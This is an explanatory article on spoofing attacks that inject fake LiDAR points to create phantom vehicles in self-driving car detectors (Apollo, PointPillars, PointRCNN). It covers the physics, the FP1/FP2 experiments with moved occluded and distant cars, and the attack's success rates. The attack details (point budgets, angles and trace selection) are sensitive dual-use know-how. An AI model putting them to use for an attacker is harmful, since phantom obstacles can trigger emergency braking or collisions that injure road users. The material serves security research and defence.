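# Adversarial points that mimic distant and occluded vehicles in LiDAR detection

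## How LiDAR detectors find vehicles

LiDAR (light detection and ranging) measures distance by firing laser pulses and timing their echoes. Almost every company that builds self-driving cars uses it. A typical sensor spins on the roof, fires about a million pulses a second and turns each sweep into a point cloud, a set of 3D points that each mark the nearest surface in a beam's path. Software called an object detector searches the cloud for cars, pedestrians and cyclists and outputs a box around each one. The vehicle's planning software uses those boxes to control braking and steering.

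Many of the vehicles that a detector must find return very few points because they are far away or partly hidden. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, found a flaw in how detectors handle such vehicles. When they placed the sparse points of distant and partly hidden cars a few metres ahead of the sensor, in plain view, the detectors still reported a vehicle, although a real car at that distance would return many times more points. An attacker who can add a few dozen false points (spoofed points) to a scan can therefore create a phantom vehicle, one that the detector reports where none exists. The flaw comes from how the sensor samples a scene and what engineers train detectors to do with the samples.

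### From echo to point

A LiDAR sensor emits a pulse of light, and a surface reflects a little of it back. If the round trip takes time t and light travels at speed c, the surface is at distance d = ct/2, because the light covers the distance twice. An echo from a car 8 m away arrives after about 53 nanoseconds, and one from a car 40 m away arrives after about 267. The sensor also records the direction of each pulse, which combines with the distance to give a point in space. It records the strength of the echo too, called intensity.

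A car's bodywork blocks the pulse, so each point marks the first solid surface along its beam, and the sensor records nothing from behind that surface. A small exception occurs at edges, where part of a pulse can pass the first surface and hit something farther away, which some sensors record as a second echo. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) describes the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of driving recordings that includes two echoes per pulse.

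Hu, Ziglar and colleagues (2019), in *What You See is What You Get*, call a LiDAR sweep "2.5D" because it holds a depth for each direction but no information about what lies beyond. They add that a point is also evidence about the space between it and the sensor. If a beam travelled 30 m before it hit a wall, those 30 m must be empty, which engineers call free space. Most detectors of the time took a plain list of x, y and z coordinates as input, which drops this information.

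### Why distant cars return few points

The sensor fires at fixed angular steps, so its beams spread apart as they travel. Take a horizontal step Δα and a vertical step Δε, both in radians. At distance R, neighbouring beams land RΔα apart sideways and RΔε apart vertically. A flat surface of width W and height H that faces the sensor then catches about W/(RΔα) beams across and H/(RΔε) beams down. Multiplying the two gives the number of points:

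N ≈ WH / (R² Δα Δε)

The number of LiDAR points on a car falls with the square of its distance because the car's apparent width and height both shrink in inverse proportion to distance. A car five times as far away returns one twenty-fifth of the points.

Velodyne's HDL-64E, a 64-beam sensor common in research on self-driving cars, serves for an illustration. The maker's data sheet, Velodyne's *HDL-64E S3*, gives a horizontal step of 0.08° to 0.35° over rotation rates of 5 to 20 turns a second, which works out at about 0.17° for 10 turns. For the vertical step the sheet has a rounded 0.4°. The specification in DirectIndustry's *HDL-64E Datasheet* divides a 26.8° field into 64 equal parts, or 0.42° each. With those steps, the beams land 2.4 cm apart sideways and 5.9 cm apart vertically at 8 m, and 12 cm and 29 cm apart at 40 m. A car's rear 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high then returns roughly the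 following:

| Distance | Beams across | Beams down | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 m | 76 | 26 | 1,900 |
| 16 m | 38 | 13 | 480 |
| 24 m | 25 | 9 | 220 |
| 40 m | 15 | 5 | 78 |
| 60 m | 10 | 3 | 34 |

(The last column multiplies the beam counts before rounding.) The calculation treats the car as a flat board that returns every pulse. Real cars have windows, dark paint and sides, so their point counts vary around these estimates. The estimate still agrees well with recorded data. Sun and colleagues report that a fully visible car 5 to 8 m ahead, in the zone they call front-near, returns around 2,000 points and spans about 15° horizontally.

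A car can also return fewer points because another car blocks part of it. The nearer car is the occluder, and the farther one is the occluded vehicle. If the rear of a car 1.8 m wide is 8 m straight ahead of the sensor, its shadow is 3.6 m wide at 16 m, because the beams spread with distance. A second car at 16 m, with its centre 1.5 m to one side, would return about 480 points if nothing blocked it. The shadow covers two thirds of its width and leaves about 160 points, all from a strip 60 cm wide at one edge (ignoring any beams from a roof-mounted sensor that pass over the nearer car). If the second car were 40 cm closer to the shadow's centre, the strip would be 20 cm wide and return about 50 points.

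Distant and occluded cars both have a legitimate reason for returning few points, and the scan contains evidence of it. The points are either far from the sensor or behind another object.

### From points to boxes

A detector represents each vehicle as a box described by seven numbers: three for its centre, three for its length, width and height, and one for its heading. Each box also has a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Most detectors produce many more boxes than there are objects, then remove near-duplicates and boxes that score below a set threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces missed vehicles but increases false alarms.

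LiDAR point clouds are hard to process with convolutional networks, the standard tool for images. These networks combine each pixel with its neighbours on a full grid, but a point cloud has no grid and is mostly empty space. Sun and colleagues sorted the leading detectors of 2020 into three families by how they handle this problem, and chose one detector from each.

**Bird's-eye view: Apollo 5.0.** Apollo is the open-source driving system of the Chinese company Baidu. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, traced the path of the data through an earlier version, 2.5. Apollo first uses a detailed map to drop points that lie off the road. It then looks down on the rest from above and divides the ground into 512 × 512 cells. For each cell, fixed formulas compute eight numbers:

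- the greatest and the mean height of the cell's points
- the intensity of the highest point and the mean intensity
- the number of points, and whether there are any at all
- the cell's direction and distance from the sensor

A neural network turns this grid into predictions for each cell, including the probability that the cell belongs to an obstacle and the offset to that obstacle's centre. Ordinary code then keeps cells with a probability above 0.5, links them into clusters, drops clusters with a low average confidence and fits a box to the points in each remaining cluster. Version 5.0 works similarly, with six numbers per cell. Sun and colleagues report that none of the six encodes location, which suggests that Baidu removed direction and distance.

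A voxel is a small block of space, the 3D counterpart of a pixel. *PointPillars* (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018) simplifies the voxel grid by dividing space only along the ground, into vertical columns 16 cm square. About 97% of the columns in a typical scan are empty, and the method skips them. In the remaining columns, it describes each point with nine numbers: its coordinates and intensity, its distance from the average of the column's points along each axis, and its offset from the column's centre. A small network converts every point into 64 features and keeps the largest value of each feature in the column. Training determines what these features measure, which is the main difference from Apollo's fixed formulas. The columns then form an image seen from above, with 64 channels instead of a photograph's three, and a convolutional network processes this image.

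PointPillars predicts boxes by first laying template boxes, called anchors, over the ground. The car anchor is 1.6 m wide, 3.9 m long and 1.5 m high, and each position has one at 0° and one at 90°. For every anchor, the network outputs a confidence score and corrections to position, size and heading. PointPillars processes 62 scans a second, much faster than its predecessors. Autoware, another open-source driving platform, adopted it.

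*PointRCNN* (Shi, Wang and Li, 2018) works directly on points, without a grid, and has two stages. The first stage classifies every point as foreground (part of an object) or background. Each foreground point also proposes a complete box for its object, so one car yields many overlapping proposals. The method removes duplicates and passes the best 100 proposals to the second stage. That stage slightly enlarges each proposal, gathers the points inside, and expresses their coordinates relative to the box, with the origin at its centre and one axis along its heading. A second network then corrects the box and scores it. The change of coordinates removes information about how far away the object is, so Shi and colleagues add each point's distance from the sensor as an extra input. They explain that this information is needed because points become sparser with distance.

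PointPillars and PointRCNN thus both receive distance in some form, so either network could in principle learn that 78 points are plenty for a car at 40 m but far too few for an unobstructed car at 8 m. Ordinary recordings do little to teach this, because they contain no unobstructed, car-like clusters of 78 points at 8 m that could be labeled as false detections during training.

### Whole cars from visible parts

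In the training data, the label for a car is a box around the whole car, even if the sensor recorded only part of it. The network is trained to reproduce that box, so it must output a box about four metres long, with the right heading, from a strip of bumper 60 cm wide. Computer-vision researchers call this amodal detection. Even vehicles with five or fewer points count as vehicles the detector should find in the Waymo Open Dataset, which puts them in the harder of two classes and excludes only objects with no points.

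Safe driving depends on detecting vehicles that are partly hidden or far away. A car half hidden behind a parked van may be about to pull out, so the planning software needs to know where its hidden front end is and which way it faces. At 100 km/h, a vehicle covers 40 m in 1.4 seconds, and a detector that needed more than 78 points to report a stopped car would leave less time than that to brake. Requiring 1,000 points for every car would remove sparse phantoms, but the detector would also miss every real car beyond about 11 m.

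Detectors also do worst on cars with few LiDAR points. Lang and colleagues report that PointPillars often misses partly occluded and faraway cars. When Waymo's researchers retrained the same design on their own data, its accuracy score for vehicles was 82.3 within 30 m, 59.2 between 30 and 50 m, and 35.7 beyond that. Because cars with few points leave the most room for improvement, researchers have good reason to build detectors that respond to fewer and fewer points.

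### Datasets and scores

Two datasets supply most of the scans in this field. KITTI, released in 2012, has 7,518 scans for testing and 7,481 labelled scans, which researchers usually split into 3,712 for training and 3,769 for validation. Its labels cover only objects in view of its forward camera, and its three grades of difficulty (easy, moderate and hard) reflect how much of an object is hidden or cut off at the edge of the image. The Waymo Open Dataset is far larger, with 1,150 scenes of 20 seconds each and about 12 million labelled 3D boxes, compared with KITTI's 80,000.

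Waymo's main sensor also samples more finely. Its horizontal step is 0.1358°, according to *ATLAS*, a benchmark for attacks on LiDAR (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026), and its 64 beams cover a vertical field of only 20°. If those beams were evenly spaced, the car at 40 m in the table above would return about 130 points instead of 78. Point counts from the two datasets are therefore not interchangeable.

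Both benchmarks use intersection over union (IoU) to decide whether a predicted box is correct. IoU is the volume that the predicted and labelled boxes share, divided by the volume that they cover together. Identical boxes score 1, and boxes that do not touch score 0. Predicted boxes for cars usually need an IoU of at least 0.7. At that threshold, a box of exactly the right size and heading, 3.9 m long and 1.6 m wide, fails if it is 69 cm too far forward or 28 cm too far to one side.

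Average precision (AP) condenses a detector's performance into one number. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Lowering the confidence threshold step by step raises recall and tends to lower precision, which traces out a curve p(r). Waymo's version of the score is

AP = 100 ∫₀¹ max{p(r′) : r′ ≥ r} dr,

the area under that curve after smoothing out its dips. A perfect detector scores 100. Its mean over object classes is mAP. On KITTI's test scans, PointPillars reached 79.1 for easy cars, 75.0 for moderate and 68.3 for hard. All of these figures come from unattacked scans. A high AP consequently says nothing about how a detector responds to a pattern of points that no real scene could produce.

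The corresponding measure for attacks is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked scans in which the detector reports the phantom. Studies use different criteria for success. Sun and colleagues count a success when the detector outputs a vehicle at the target location with a confidence above its default threshold. Zhang and colleagues require a predicted box that overlaps the phantom's own box with an IoU of at least 0.7. Success rates from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable, since a phantom car detected half a metre too far to one side could meet the confidence criterion but would fail the IoU one.

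### The threat

Research on sensor spoofing mostly assumes that the attacker cannot get into the vehicle, change its settings or install software on it. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Xu, Han and colleagues (2022), explains that the attacker can only alter the surroundings or interfere with what the sensors measure. With LiDAR, the attacker sends light that the sensor registers as an echo. The sensor computes distance from arrival time, so a false pulse at the right moment becomes a point where there is no surface. Cao and colleagues observe that such an attack is very hard for the sensor to recognise, because the false light arrives through the same channel as the real light and nothing interferes with the processing afterwards. The light source could stand at the roadside or travel in a nearby vehicle.

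Studies differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. Cao and colleagues assumed full access to the detector's internals (a white-box attack), while Sun and colleagues assumed no access to the detector (a black-box attack). Black-box attacks are more worrying for defenders because they don't require access to perception software, which few companies publish.

A phantom obstacle just ahead of a fast-moving car can trigger an emergency stop, which may injure passengers or cause a rear-end collision. A phantom in front of a car waiting at a red light can keep it there after the light has changed, blocking the junction. Cao and colleagues produced both outcomes in Apollo's simulator, using driving data that Baidu had recorded on real roads. These results are good evidence of how Apollo's planning software treats a false obstacle, but weaker evidence of how a car in traffic would react, because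 it may carry other sensors that contradict the LiDAR.

An attacker is limited by the number of points the equipment can inject in one scan, called the point budget, and by the angle over which it can spread them. In 2019 Cao and colleagues spoofed points within a window 8° wide, and 60 points were enough to fool Apollo 2.5. A year later Sun and colleagues could place up to 200 points within 10° (later equipment can inject thousands). Neither budget is nearly enough to copy a nearby car faithfully, since a car at 8 m returns about 1,900 points over nearly 13°. But 200 points are two and a half times what the same car returns from 40 m, and more than the 160 it returns from 16 m with two thirds of its width hidden.

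## Moving the points of distant and occluded cars

Sixty spoofed points were enough to create a phantom car in Apollo 2.5, but only in the right arrangement. Cao and colleagues first tried injecting points without regard to how the detector worked, and none of these attempts produced an obstacle. They captured spoofed points from a real sensor indoors, added them to scans Baidu had recorded on roads in Sunnyvale, California, and ran Apollo's perception software on the combined data. They first injected the captured points unchanged, and did the same with points from an attack Hocheol Shin's group published in 2017. Then they tried 100 different angles around the car. Finally, they generated 100 random patterns, each with 160 points at a distance of 4 to 6 m.

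Cao and colleagues suspected that their equipment covered too narrow an angle and too few rows of the scan to imitate a real car. That can't be the whole reason, because the traces (sets of points injected as one object) that later worked had the same limits. The random patterns also had well over twice as many points as the successful traces, so the number of points doesn't explain the difference either.

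### Traces tuned to one detector

To find an arrangement that worked, Cao and colleagues turned to optimisation, in an attack they named Adv-LiDAR. Their optimiser could turn a captured trace around the sensor, move it nearer or farther, and stretch its height. It could not move single points. After each adjustment it fed the altered scan to Apollo's own network and computed a loss over the cells of the ground grid:

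L = Σ w(c) · [1 − O(c) · P(c)]

O(c) is the network's estimate of the probability that cell c belongs to an obstacle, and P(c) is its confidence in the detection. The weight w(c) is largest at the target position and fades with distance from it. A lower L means the network is closer to reporting an obstacle at the target. The loss includes both O and P because Apollo's later processing filters on each in turn.

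The optimiser often got stuck because L has many small dips and otherwise changes little as the trace moves. Starting from a grid of positions instead of one raised the average success rate from 18.9% to 43.3% across budgets of 20, 40 and 60 points. With 60 points, the attack worked about 75% of the time. Cao and colleagues measured this on 300 scans from a 30-second recording. At roughly ten scans a second, that is nearly every scan from one short drive, so the figure is better evidence about that stretch of road than about traffic in general.

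The detector classified every successful phantom as a vehicle, although the optimisation had targeted obstacles of any kind. The attack also tolerated some change in the scene and in the spoofed points. When Cao and colleagues reused a successful trace in the next 15 scans, about 1.5 seconds of driving, it still worked more than 75% of the time on average. When they captured the spoofed points again and applied the same adjustment, the attack worked 90% of the time. Sun and colleagues drew a less favourable conclusion from the same analysis, because the success rate fell as the scene changed from the one used to optimise the trace.

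Sun and colleagues used Adv-LiDAR to make 20 traces that fooled Apollo 5.0, then tried them on PointPillars and PointRCNN. None of the traces fooled either detector. This rules out easy transfer, though 0 successes in 20 is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

An attacker also could not simply repeat the optimisation on another detector. The method follows gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the loss, and it needs them for every step between the raw points and the network's output. Cao and colleagues therefore wrote a smooth approximation of Apollo's pre-processing. PointPillars sorts points into columns and stacks them, and Sun and colleagues considered it an open question whether anyone could approximate those steps in the same way.

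The point counts made Sun and colleagues doubt that these failures meant the problem was peculiar to Apollo. Apollo had accepted 60 points over 8° as a car at a distance where, according to statistics on KITTI, a real car returns about 2,000 points over 15°. They reasoned that the network had failed to learn some physical regularity of LiDAR data, and that other detectors might have failed to learn it too.

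### Two hypotheses

A real car returns as few as 60 points if it is far away or if something hides most of it. Sun and colleagues turned each case into a hypothesis about false positives, which they labelled FP1 and FP2:

- **FP1:** If a detector finds an occluded vehicle in an unaltered scan, it will still report a vehicle when the same points are at a front-near location.
- **FP2:** If a detector finds a distant vehicle in an unaltered scan, it will still report a vehicle when the same points are at a front-near location.

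Both hypotheses apply only to cars that the detector has already found, and neither involves optimisation. If they are true, an attacker needs no access to the detector, because the points of almost any distant or half-hidden car will work.

Testing them requires only recorded scans and some geometry. To move a car, Sun and colleagues rotated its points around the sensor by an angle θ and then shifted them by a distance τ along the new line of sight. With the sensor at the origin, a point (x, y, z) moves to

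x′ = x cos θ − y sin θ + τ cos(θ + α)
y′ = x sin θ + y cos θ + τ sin(θ + α)
z′ = z

where α is the car's original direction from the sensor, arctan(y/x). A negative τ brings the car closer. For a car 40 m away and 10° to the left, for example, θ = −10° and τ = −32 m put it 8 m straight ahead. Intensity stays the same, and so does height.

The car keeps its shape as long as all its points share the same α. With a separate α for each point, a car moved from 40 m to 8 m would shrink to a fifth of its width. The same side of the car also still faces the sensor, because the car rotates around the sensor, not its own centre. The detector therefore receives the same arrangement of points as before, but in a place where a real car could not have produced it.

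### The occluded cars

For FP1, Sun and colleagues randomly chose 100 scans from KITTI's validation set, each with an occluded car as its target. They ran all three detectors (Apollo 5.0, PointPillars and PointRCNN) on the unaltered scans and recorded the confidence score s for each target. They then moved the target's points to between 5 and 8 m ahead, made sure that no other object stood between them and the sensor, and ran the detectors again to get a new score s′. The relative change in confidence is

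e = |s′ − s| / s

Every detector found every moved car, although a detector that accounted for the missing occluder should have given these cars much lower scores or not reported them. In 99.5% of cases the confidence changed by less than 10%, so a car that had scored 0.80 would have scored between 0.72 and 0.88. The percentage must be approximate, since 99.5% is not a whole number of cars out of 100 or of results out of 300. The formula uses the absolute difference, so it does not distinguish rises from falls.

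Sun and colleagues set no upper limit on the number of points in this test, so a lightly hidden car at 15 m could have qualified with several hundred points, more than the 200 their equipment could inject. The test is therefore good evidence about the detectors but doesn't by itself show that an attacker could exploit them.

One of their examples did fit the budget easily. It used the 38 points from the visible part of an occluded car. Placed 6 m ahead, these points covered 4.92° horizontally, a strip about half a metre wide, and all three detectors reported a car there. An attacker could inject five times as many points and spread them over twice the angle.

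### The distant cars

The FP2 test used the same steps on 100 cars more than 30 m away. This cut-off limits the number of points more tightly. By the inverse-square rule, the flat rear of a car that returns 1,900 points at 8 m returns about 135 at 30 m, although a car seen at an angle returns more because its side is also visible. Most of these cars therefore probably had point counts within or close to the attacker's budget.

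All three detectors again found all 100 moved cars, and in 99.5% of cases the confidence changed by less than 7.5%. A shorter version of the work by Sun and colleagues compares a distant car with 43 points to a front-near car with 1,680 points over 17.8°, a ratio of 39 to 1. The distant car should gain more than 1,600 points when it is moved forward, but the detectors gave it nearly the same score without them.

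Moving an occluded car changes its distance and also separates it from its occluder, so a large drop in confidence would have been hard to attribute to either change. Confidence did not drop much, so unless the two effects cancelled out in car after car, the scores depended on neither the distance nor the occluder. They depended almost entirely on the car's own points and their arrangement.

A real spoofer has to place each point along a beam that the sensor fires, but in these tests Sun and colleagues moved the recorded points without adjusting them to fit the beams. They added that restriction when they built a full attack from the two findings. With more than 60 points, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on all three detectors. The tests also cover only detectors that process one scan at a time, while Zhang and colleagues examine newer detectors that combine several scans.

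### Inter-occlusion and intra-occlusion

Sun and colleagues described two physical rules that the moved cars violate. The first, inter-occlusion, is that a partly hidden vehicle must have another object between it and the sensor. The second, intra-occlusion, is that a solid vehicle's near surface blocks beams from reaching its interior and the space behind it.

Moving an occluded car breaks the inter-occlusion rule. In the original scan, the occluder is nearer to the sensor, in the same directions as the missing part of the car. The experiment moves the occluded car's points but not the occluder's. At the new location, most of the car is still missing, even though nothing in front of it blocks the sensor's view.

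A distant car has no occluder, so moving its points forward breaks only the intra-occlusion rule. The points keep the spacing that the beams had at the greater distance, but the beams are much closer together at the new location. If a car's rear returned 78 points at 40 m and those points are moved to 8 m, about 1,900 beams pass through the area that the rear should fill, and only 78 of them end there. The other 1,800 or so continue to the road or whatever lies behind, which they could not do if the car were solid.

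Sun and colleagues match each hypothesis with one rule, FP1 with inter-occlusion and FP2 with intra-occlusion. The geometry suggests that a moved occluded car usually violates both rules. Their 38-point example is a strip that spans 4.92° at 6 m, or about 29 beams across at the sensor's horizontal step of 0.17°. If the strip was as tall as a car's rear (about 1.5 m), about 980 beams should have hit it, but only 38 did. The strip is therefore far too sparse even for the part of the car it is supposed to show, and the rest of the car has no points at all, so it blocks no beams either. Only inter-occlusion involves a second object, and it matters most when the visible strip is dense.

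*Behind the Curtain* (2021), which describes a detector designed to reconstruct the hidden parts of cars, divides up missing points in a similar way. It attributes gaps in a car's shape to external occlusion, self-occlusion and signal miss. In external occlusion, another object blocks the car, and in self-occlusion, the car's near side blocks its far side. Signal miss, which matches neither of the two rules, covers parts of a car that should have returned an echo but did not.

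Signal miss makes the intra-occlusion rule less strict, because some beams pass through a real car's windows and hit something behind it, and some that strike dark paint never return a measurable echo. A genuine front-near car could therefore have a few hundred beams unaccounted for. It could hardly have 96% of them unaccounted for, as the car moved from 40 m to 8 m does.

### Why a missing occluder makes no difference

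Sun and colleagues traced the first result to amodal detection, the prediction of a whole car's box from its visible part. A convolutional network builds its output from small neighbourhoods (3 × 3 cells at a time in PointPillars), so it responds most strongly to local patterns. In 3D space, a car and its occluder can be many metres apart. The network may therefore never learn to check whether an occluder accounts for the missing part of a car, and may instead learn to predict the box from the visible points alone.

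Training on ordinary recordings does not teach a network to check for occluders, because every half-hidden car in them has one, and a network that ignores occluders does just as well as one that checks. Some training methods may make the problem worse by separating cars from their surroundings. For example, Shi and colleagues paste labelled cars from other scans into PointRCNN's training scenes.

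The locality argument needs care, because a network with small filters can still draw on a large area. Each layer combines the outputs of the layer before, so the area that influences a result grows with depth. Lang and colleagues describe a network for PointPillars with 16 convolutional layers in three blocks, each at a coarser resolution than the last. These layers imply that the deepest features draw on an area about 147 columns wide, or roughly 23 m at 16 cm per column. A prediction can therefore use points up to nearly 12 m away in each direction, so a prediction for a car at 16 m can use points from an occluder at 8 m.

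PointPillars could therefore have linked the two cars but evidently did not. That leaves the weaker argument that networks tend to rely on nearby evidence when it is sufficient. Sun and colleagues put it this way in their conference talk, saying that neural networks "prefer local features".

PointRCNN fits the argument for a different reason. Its first stage groups neighbouring points at several scales instead of running convolutions over a grid, and Shi and colleagues report that this gives each point some information about its surroundings. The second stage, which computes the detector's confidence in a box, takes in only the points inside that box after it has been enlarged by 1 m in each dimension. An occluder 8 m nearer to the sensor is far outside the enlarged box, so information about it can reach the second stage only through the features that the first stage attached to the car's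 own points.

### Why distance makes no difference

For the distant cars, Sun and colleagues argued that engineers design detectors to be insensitive to location. This is usually useful because a detector should recognize a car wherever it stands. Convolution helps by applying the same filters at every position, and the overhead view helps by showing every car at the same scale. Lang and colleagues list a "lack of scale ambiguity" and a "near lack of occlusion" among the advantages of this view. But it also removes two clues found in camera images, where a small car is probably distant and a half-covered car has its occluder right beside it.

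As evidence, Sun and colleagues pointed out that Apollo 5.0 does not include location among its input features and that PointRCNN moves the origin of its coordinates to the centre of each box. Hu and colleagues had independently reached a related conclusion in 2019. They argued that centring the points of a sweep destroys visibility information, because the sensor's position is no longer clear. They were studying accuracy on ordinary scans, not attacks, which makes the agreement more convincing. They also observed that researchers had studied visibility thoroughly for map-building but had used it little for object detection.

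However, only Apollo 5.0 easily fits the explanation. PointPillars and PointRCNN both receive distance in some form, but neither learned to any useful degree that a sparse car should be far away. Apollo 2.5's inputs also included the direction and distance of each cell, and Adv-LiDAR still fooled it. Evidently, a detector may not use location even when its inputs include it.

The two versions of Apollo nevertheless offer a hint that location matters. Unoptimised captured traces produced no obstacles in version 2.5. Sun and colleagues found that such traces often fooled version 5.0, which lacks location features, but had little effect on PointPillars and PointRCNN. We would expect this pattern if location features gave some protection. However, Sun and colleagues also had better equipment, which could inject more points, and Baidu may have changed much else between the versions.

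### What happens to point density

To recognise a moved car, a detector would need to register how dense the points are as well as how far away they are, but the design of PointPillars suggests that much of the density information is lost early on. The rear of a car 1.8 m wide spans about 11 of the detector's 16 cm columns. At 8 m, its 1,900 points average about 170 per column, but PointPillars keeps at most 100 in each and discards the rest at random. A car moved from 40 m has only 78 points, or about seven per column. These are 12 cm apart sideways, less than a column's width, so they still leave no column empty, and the sparse car occupies the same cells as the dense one when seen from above.

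The next step keeps only the largest value of each feature in a column, so the network has no direct count of the column's points. Seven points spread from the bumper to the roof can give nearly the same maxima as 100 points over the same range. Density could still have an indirect effect, for example through the average position of a column's points.

PointRCNN also partly evens out the point counts of dense and sparse cars. Its second stage randomly samples 512 points from each box, so it never uses all 1,900 points of a nearby car. This reduces the ratio of that car's points to those of a 78-point car from about 24:1 to less than 7:1.

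Apollo 2.5 took the number of points in each cell as an explicit input. If Baidu removed only direction and distance, version 5.0 kept the count and still accepted all the moved cars. In that case, the loss of density information can be at most part of the explanation. But a count is hard to interpret without distance. Seven points in a cell are normal for a car at 40 m and suspicious at 8 m, and Apollo 5.0 has no input that distinguishes the two cases.

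All of these explanations, including Sun and colleagues' own, are interpretations of the detectors' designs. The experiments with moved cars show that the three detectors ignore missing occluders and implausible distances, but not which part of the design or training is responsible. To find out, researchers would need to run an ablation, changing one part, retraining the detector and repeating the test. For instance, they could restore the distance input to Apollo 5.0, or replace the maximum in PointPillars with a measure that reflects the number of points. Sun and colleagues did not isolate their two explanations this way.

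### Points from the road

The moved cars do not fully account for Adv-LiDAR's success either. Its traces were clusters of spoofed points that the optimiser had shifted and stretched as a whole, not copies of occluded or distant cars. They did not fool PointPillars or PointRCNN, although close copies of such cars should have. In their talk, Sun and colleagues acknowledged that the flaw "only partially explains" why spoofing works.

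Cao and colleagues had found another contributor in Apollo 2.5. The box of a phantom they had made with 20 spoofed points contained 283 points, and the other 263 were real reflections from the road. Apollo's overhead grid keeps only summary figures for height, so it mixes spoofed points with the road points beneath them in the same cells. Its clustering step then assigns the road points to the obstacle. Cao and colleagues recommended removing ground points before detection or keeping more information about height.

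This weakness may help explain why the optimised traces did not transfer. An optimiser that works against Apollo can exploit how Apollo mixes spoofed points with the road, but PointPillars, which keeps the height of each point as an input, handles the same mixture differently. Points from real cars did not need to be tuned to any one detector, and they worked against all three.

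## The attack on three detectors

The moved cars showed what the detectors would accept, but an attacker cannot reproduce just any of them. Sun and colleagues could inject at most 200 points per scan, all within a horizontal angle of 10°. Distant cars often meet the first limit but fail the second. Their points keep their spacing in metres when they move closer, so the car fills a wider angle as seen from the sensor. A flat surface of width W, straight ahead at distance R, spans an angle of

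φ = 2 arctan(W / 2R)

A car's rear 1.8 m wide spans only 2.6° at 40 m. In the front-near zone it is always too wide for the attacker:

| Distance | Angle of a 1.8 m rear | Width that 10° covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 m | 20.4° | 0.87 m |
| 6 m | 17.1° | 1.05 m |
| 7 m | 14.7° | 1.22 m |
| 8 m | 12.8° | 1.40 m |

The whole rear would fit only beyond 10.3 m. The formula agrees with recorded data, since Sun and colleagues' example of a front-near car spans 17.8° at 6 m.

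A partly hidden car fits within the 10° an attacker can cover because its visible strip is narrow. The 38-point strip from the earlier test spans 4.92° at 6 m, about half that limit. An attacker could also trim a distant car to fit within 10°, but the result would look like a partly hidden car. Sun's team therefore used recorded traces from occluded vehicles for the full attack.

### Two hundred traces and 15,000 scans

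Sun and colleagues took the recorded traces from KITTI's validation scans. They sorted occluded cars with up to 200 points into 20 groups (up to 10 points, 10 to 20, and so on) and picked five at random from each group, for a total of 100.

The team simulated another 100 traces with a program that cast virtual laser beams at a 3D model of a car and recorded where they landed. They varied the car's posture and how much of it was hidden. If simulated traces work as well as recorded ones, an attacker doesn't need a library of LiDAR recordings.

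They inserted each trace by moving it to between 5 and 8 m ahead, using the same rotation and shift as before. They then applied a restriction that the earlier tests lacked, moving each point onto the nearest sensor beam and removing points that exceeded the attacker's limits. The beam adjustment changes little because at 6 m, with the 64-beam sensor's steps of 0.17° and 0.42°, no point has to move more than about 2.4 cm across the line of sight.

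Sun and colleagues tried every trace in each of KITTI's 14,999 scans, which comes to about 1.5 million attacked scans per detector for each set of traces. The evidence is less varied than that number suggests, because each group contains only five recorded and five simulated traces. The experiment shows convincingly that the attack works in many different scenes, but it provides less evidence about how much success depends on the shape of the trace.

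The attack resembles a replay attack, in which someone records a valid signal and sends it again. A replay attack normally works because the repeated data are valid, but these points are not valid at their new location.

### Success rates

The attack success rate rose with the number of points in a trace. Sun and colleagues report that it exceeded 80% on Apollo 5.0, PointPillars and PointRCNN above 60 points, and settled at around 85% above 80 points. Simulated traces succeeded about as often as recorded ones. The overall mean success rate was about 80%.

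In their account of the defences, they report a higher ASR for the undefended detectors, more than 95% "with the maximum attack capability", meaning 200 points. Both figures could be roughly right if success kept rising between 80 and 200 points, but then it did not settle at 85%, and they do not explain the discrepancy.

Other results in the same paper suggest that 85% is a rough average across detectors. In a separate test, 88.3% of attacks with 60-point traces succeeded against PointRCNN, which is already higher than the ASR supposedly reached at 80 points, and 83.6% succeeded against PointPillars. It seems safest to put the ASR at 80% to 90% for traces of 60 to 100 points, and between 85% and just over 95% at the full budget. This uncertainty hardly affects the case that the detectors are vulnerable, but it does affect comparisons with the defences, which look slightly better if the starting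 ASR is 95%.

The unoptimised traces of Sun and colleagues are a useful control, and they worked mainly on Apollo 5.0. To fool PointPillars and PointRCNN, a cluster of points must be in the right place and also look like part of a car.

*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) later tested a wider range of detectors and target distances, and also found that success levelled off at about 60 points. As few as two points could produce a false detection if the attacker chose the best distance for them. This best case shows what an attacker might achieve on some targets, but not how often an ordinary attempt would work.

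### Dependence on the threshold

An ASR depends on the detector's confidence threshold, which developers choose by trial. A detector with a strict threshold could appear robust merely because it reports less. Sun and colleagues therefore defined a second measure, the average attack success rate:

A²SR = (1/11) Σ ASR(t_r), for r = 0, 0.1, …, 1

Here t_r is the threshold at which the detector finds a share r of the real cars. At r = 0.2, for example, only the most confidently detected fifth of real cars pass, so a phantom that also passes has a higher score than most real cars. The measure compares phantoms' scores with those of real cars instead of with a fixed number.

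PointPillars generally had a higher A²SR than PointRCNN, so it gave phantoms higher confidence scores. Sun's team concluded that features computed from individual points are more robust than those computed from columns, because point features keep more detail. But at the default thresholds, PointRCNN accepted more of the 60-point attacks than PointPillars, so the ranking depends on the threshold. Two detectors are also too few to establish a rule about features, especially when they differ in many other ways.

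### Errors in position

Sun and colleagues' spoofing equipment could place points only to within about 10 cm, so they tested whether the attack would tolerate errors of that size. They used simulated traces with 60 to 70 points and multiplied the coordinates by a random factor s, drawn uniformly between 1 − ε and 1 + ε.

With the sensor at the origin, multiplying x, y and z by the same factor moves a point towards or away from the sensor along its beam. The test therefore simulates timing errors but not aiming errors. A 10 cm error corresponds to the false echo arriving two thirds of a nanosecond early or late. The average displacement at range R is Rε/2, so an average of 10 cm at 6 m requires ε of about 0.033, and the largest displacements are then about 20 cm.

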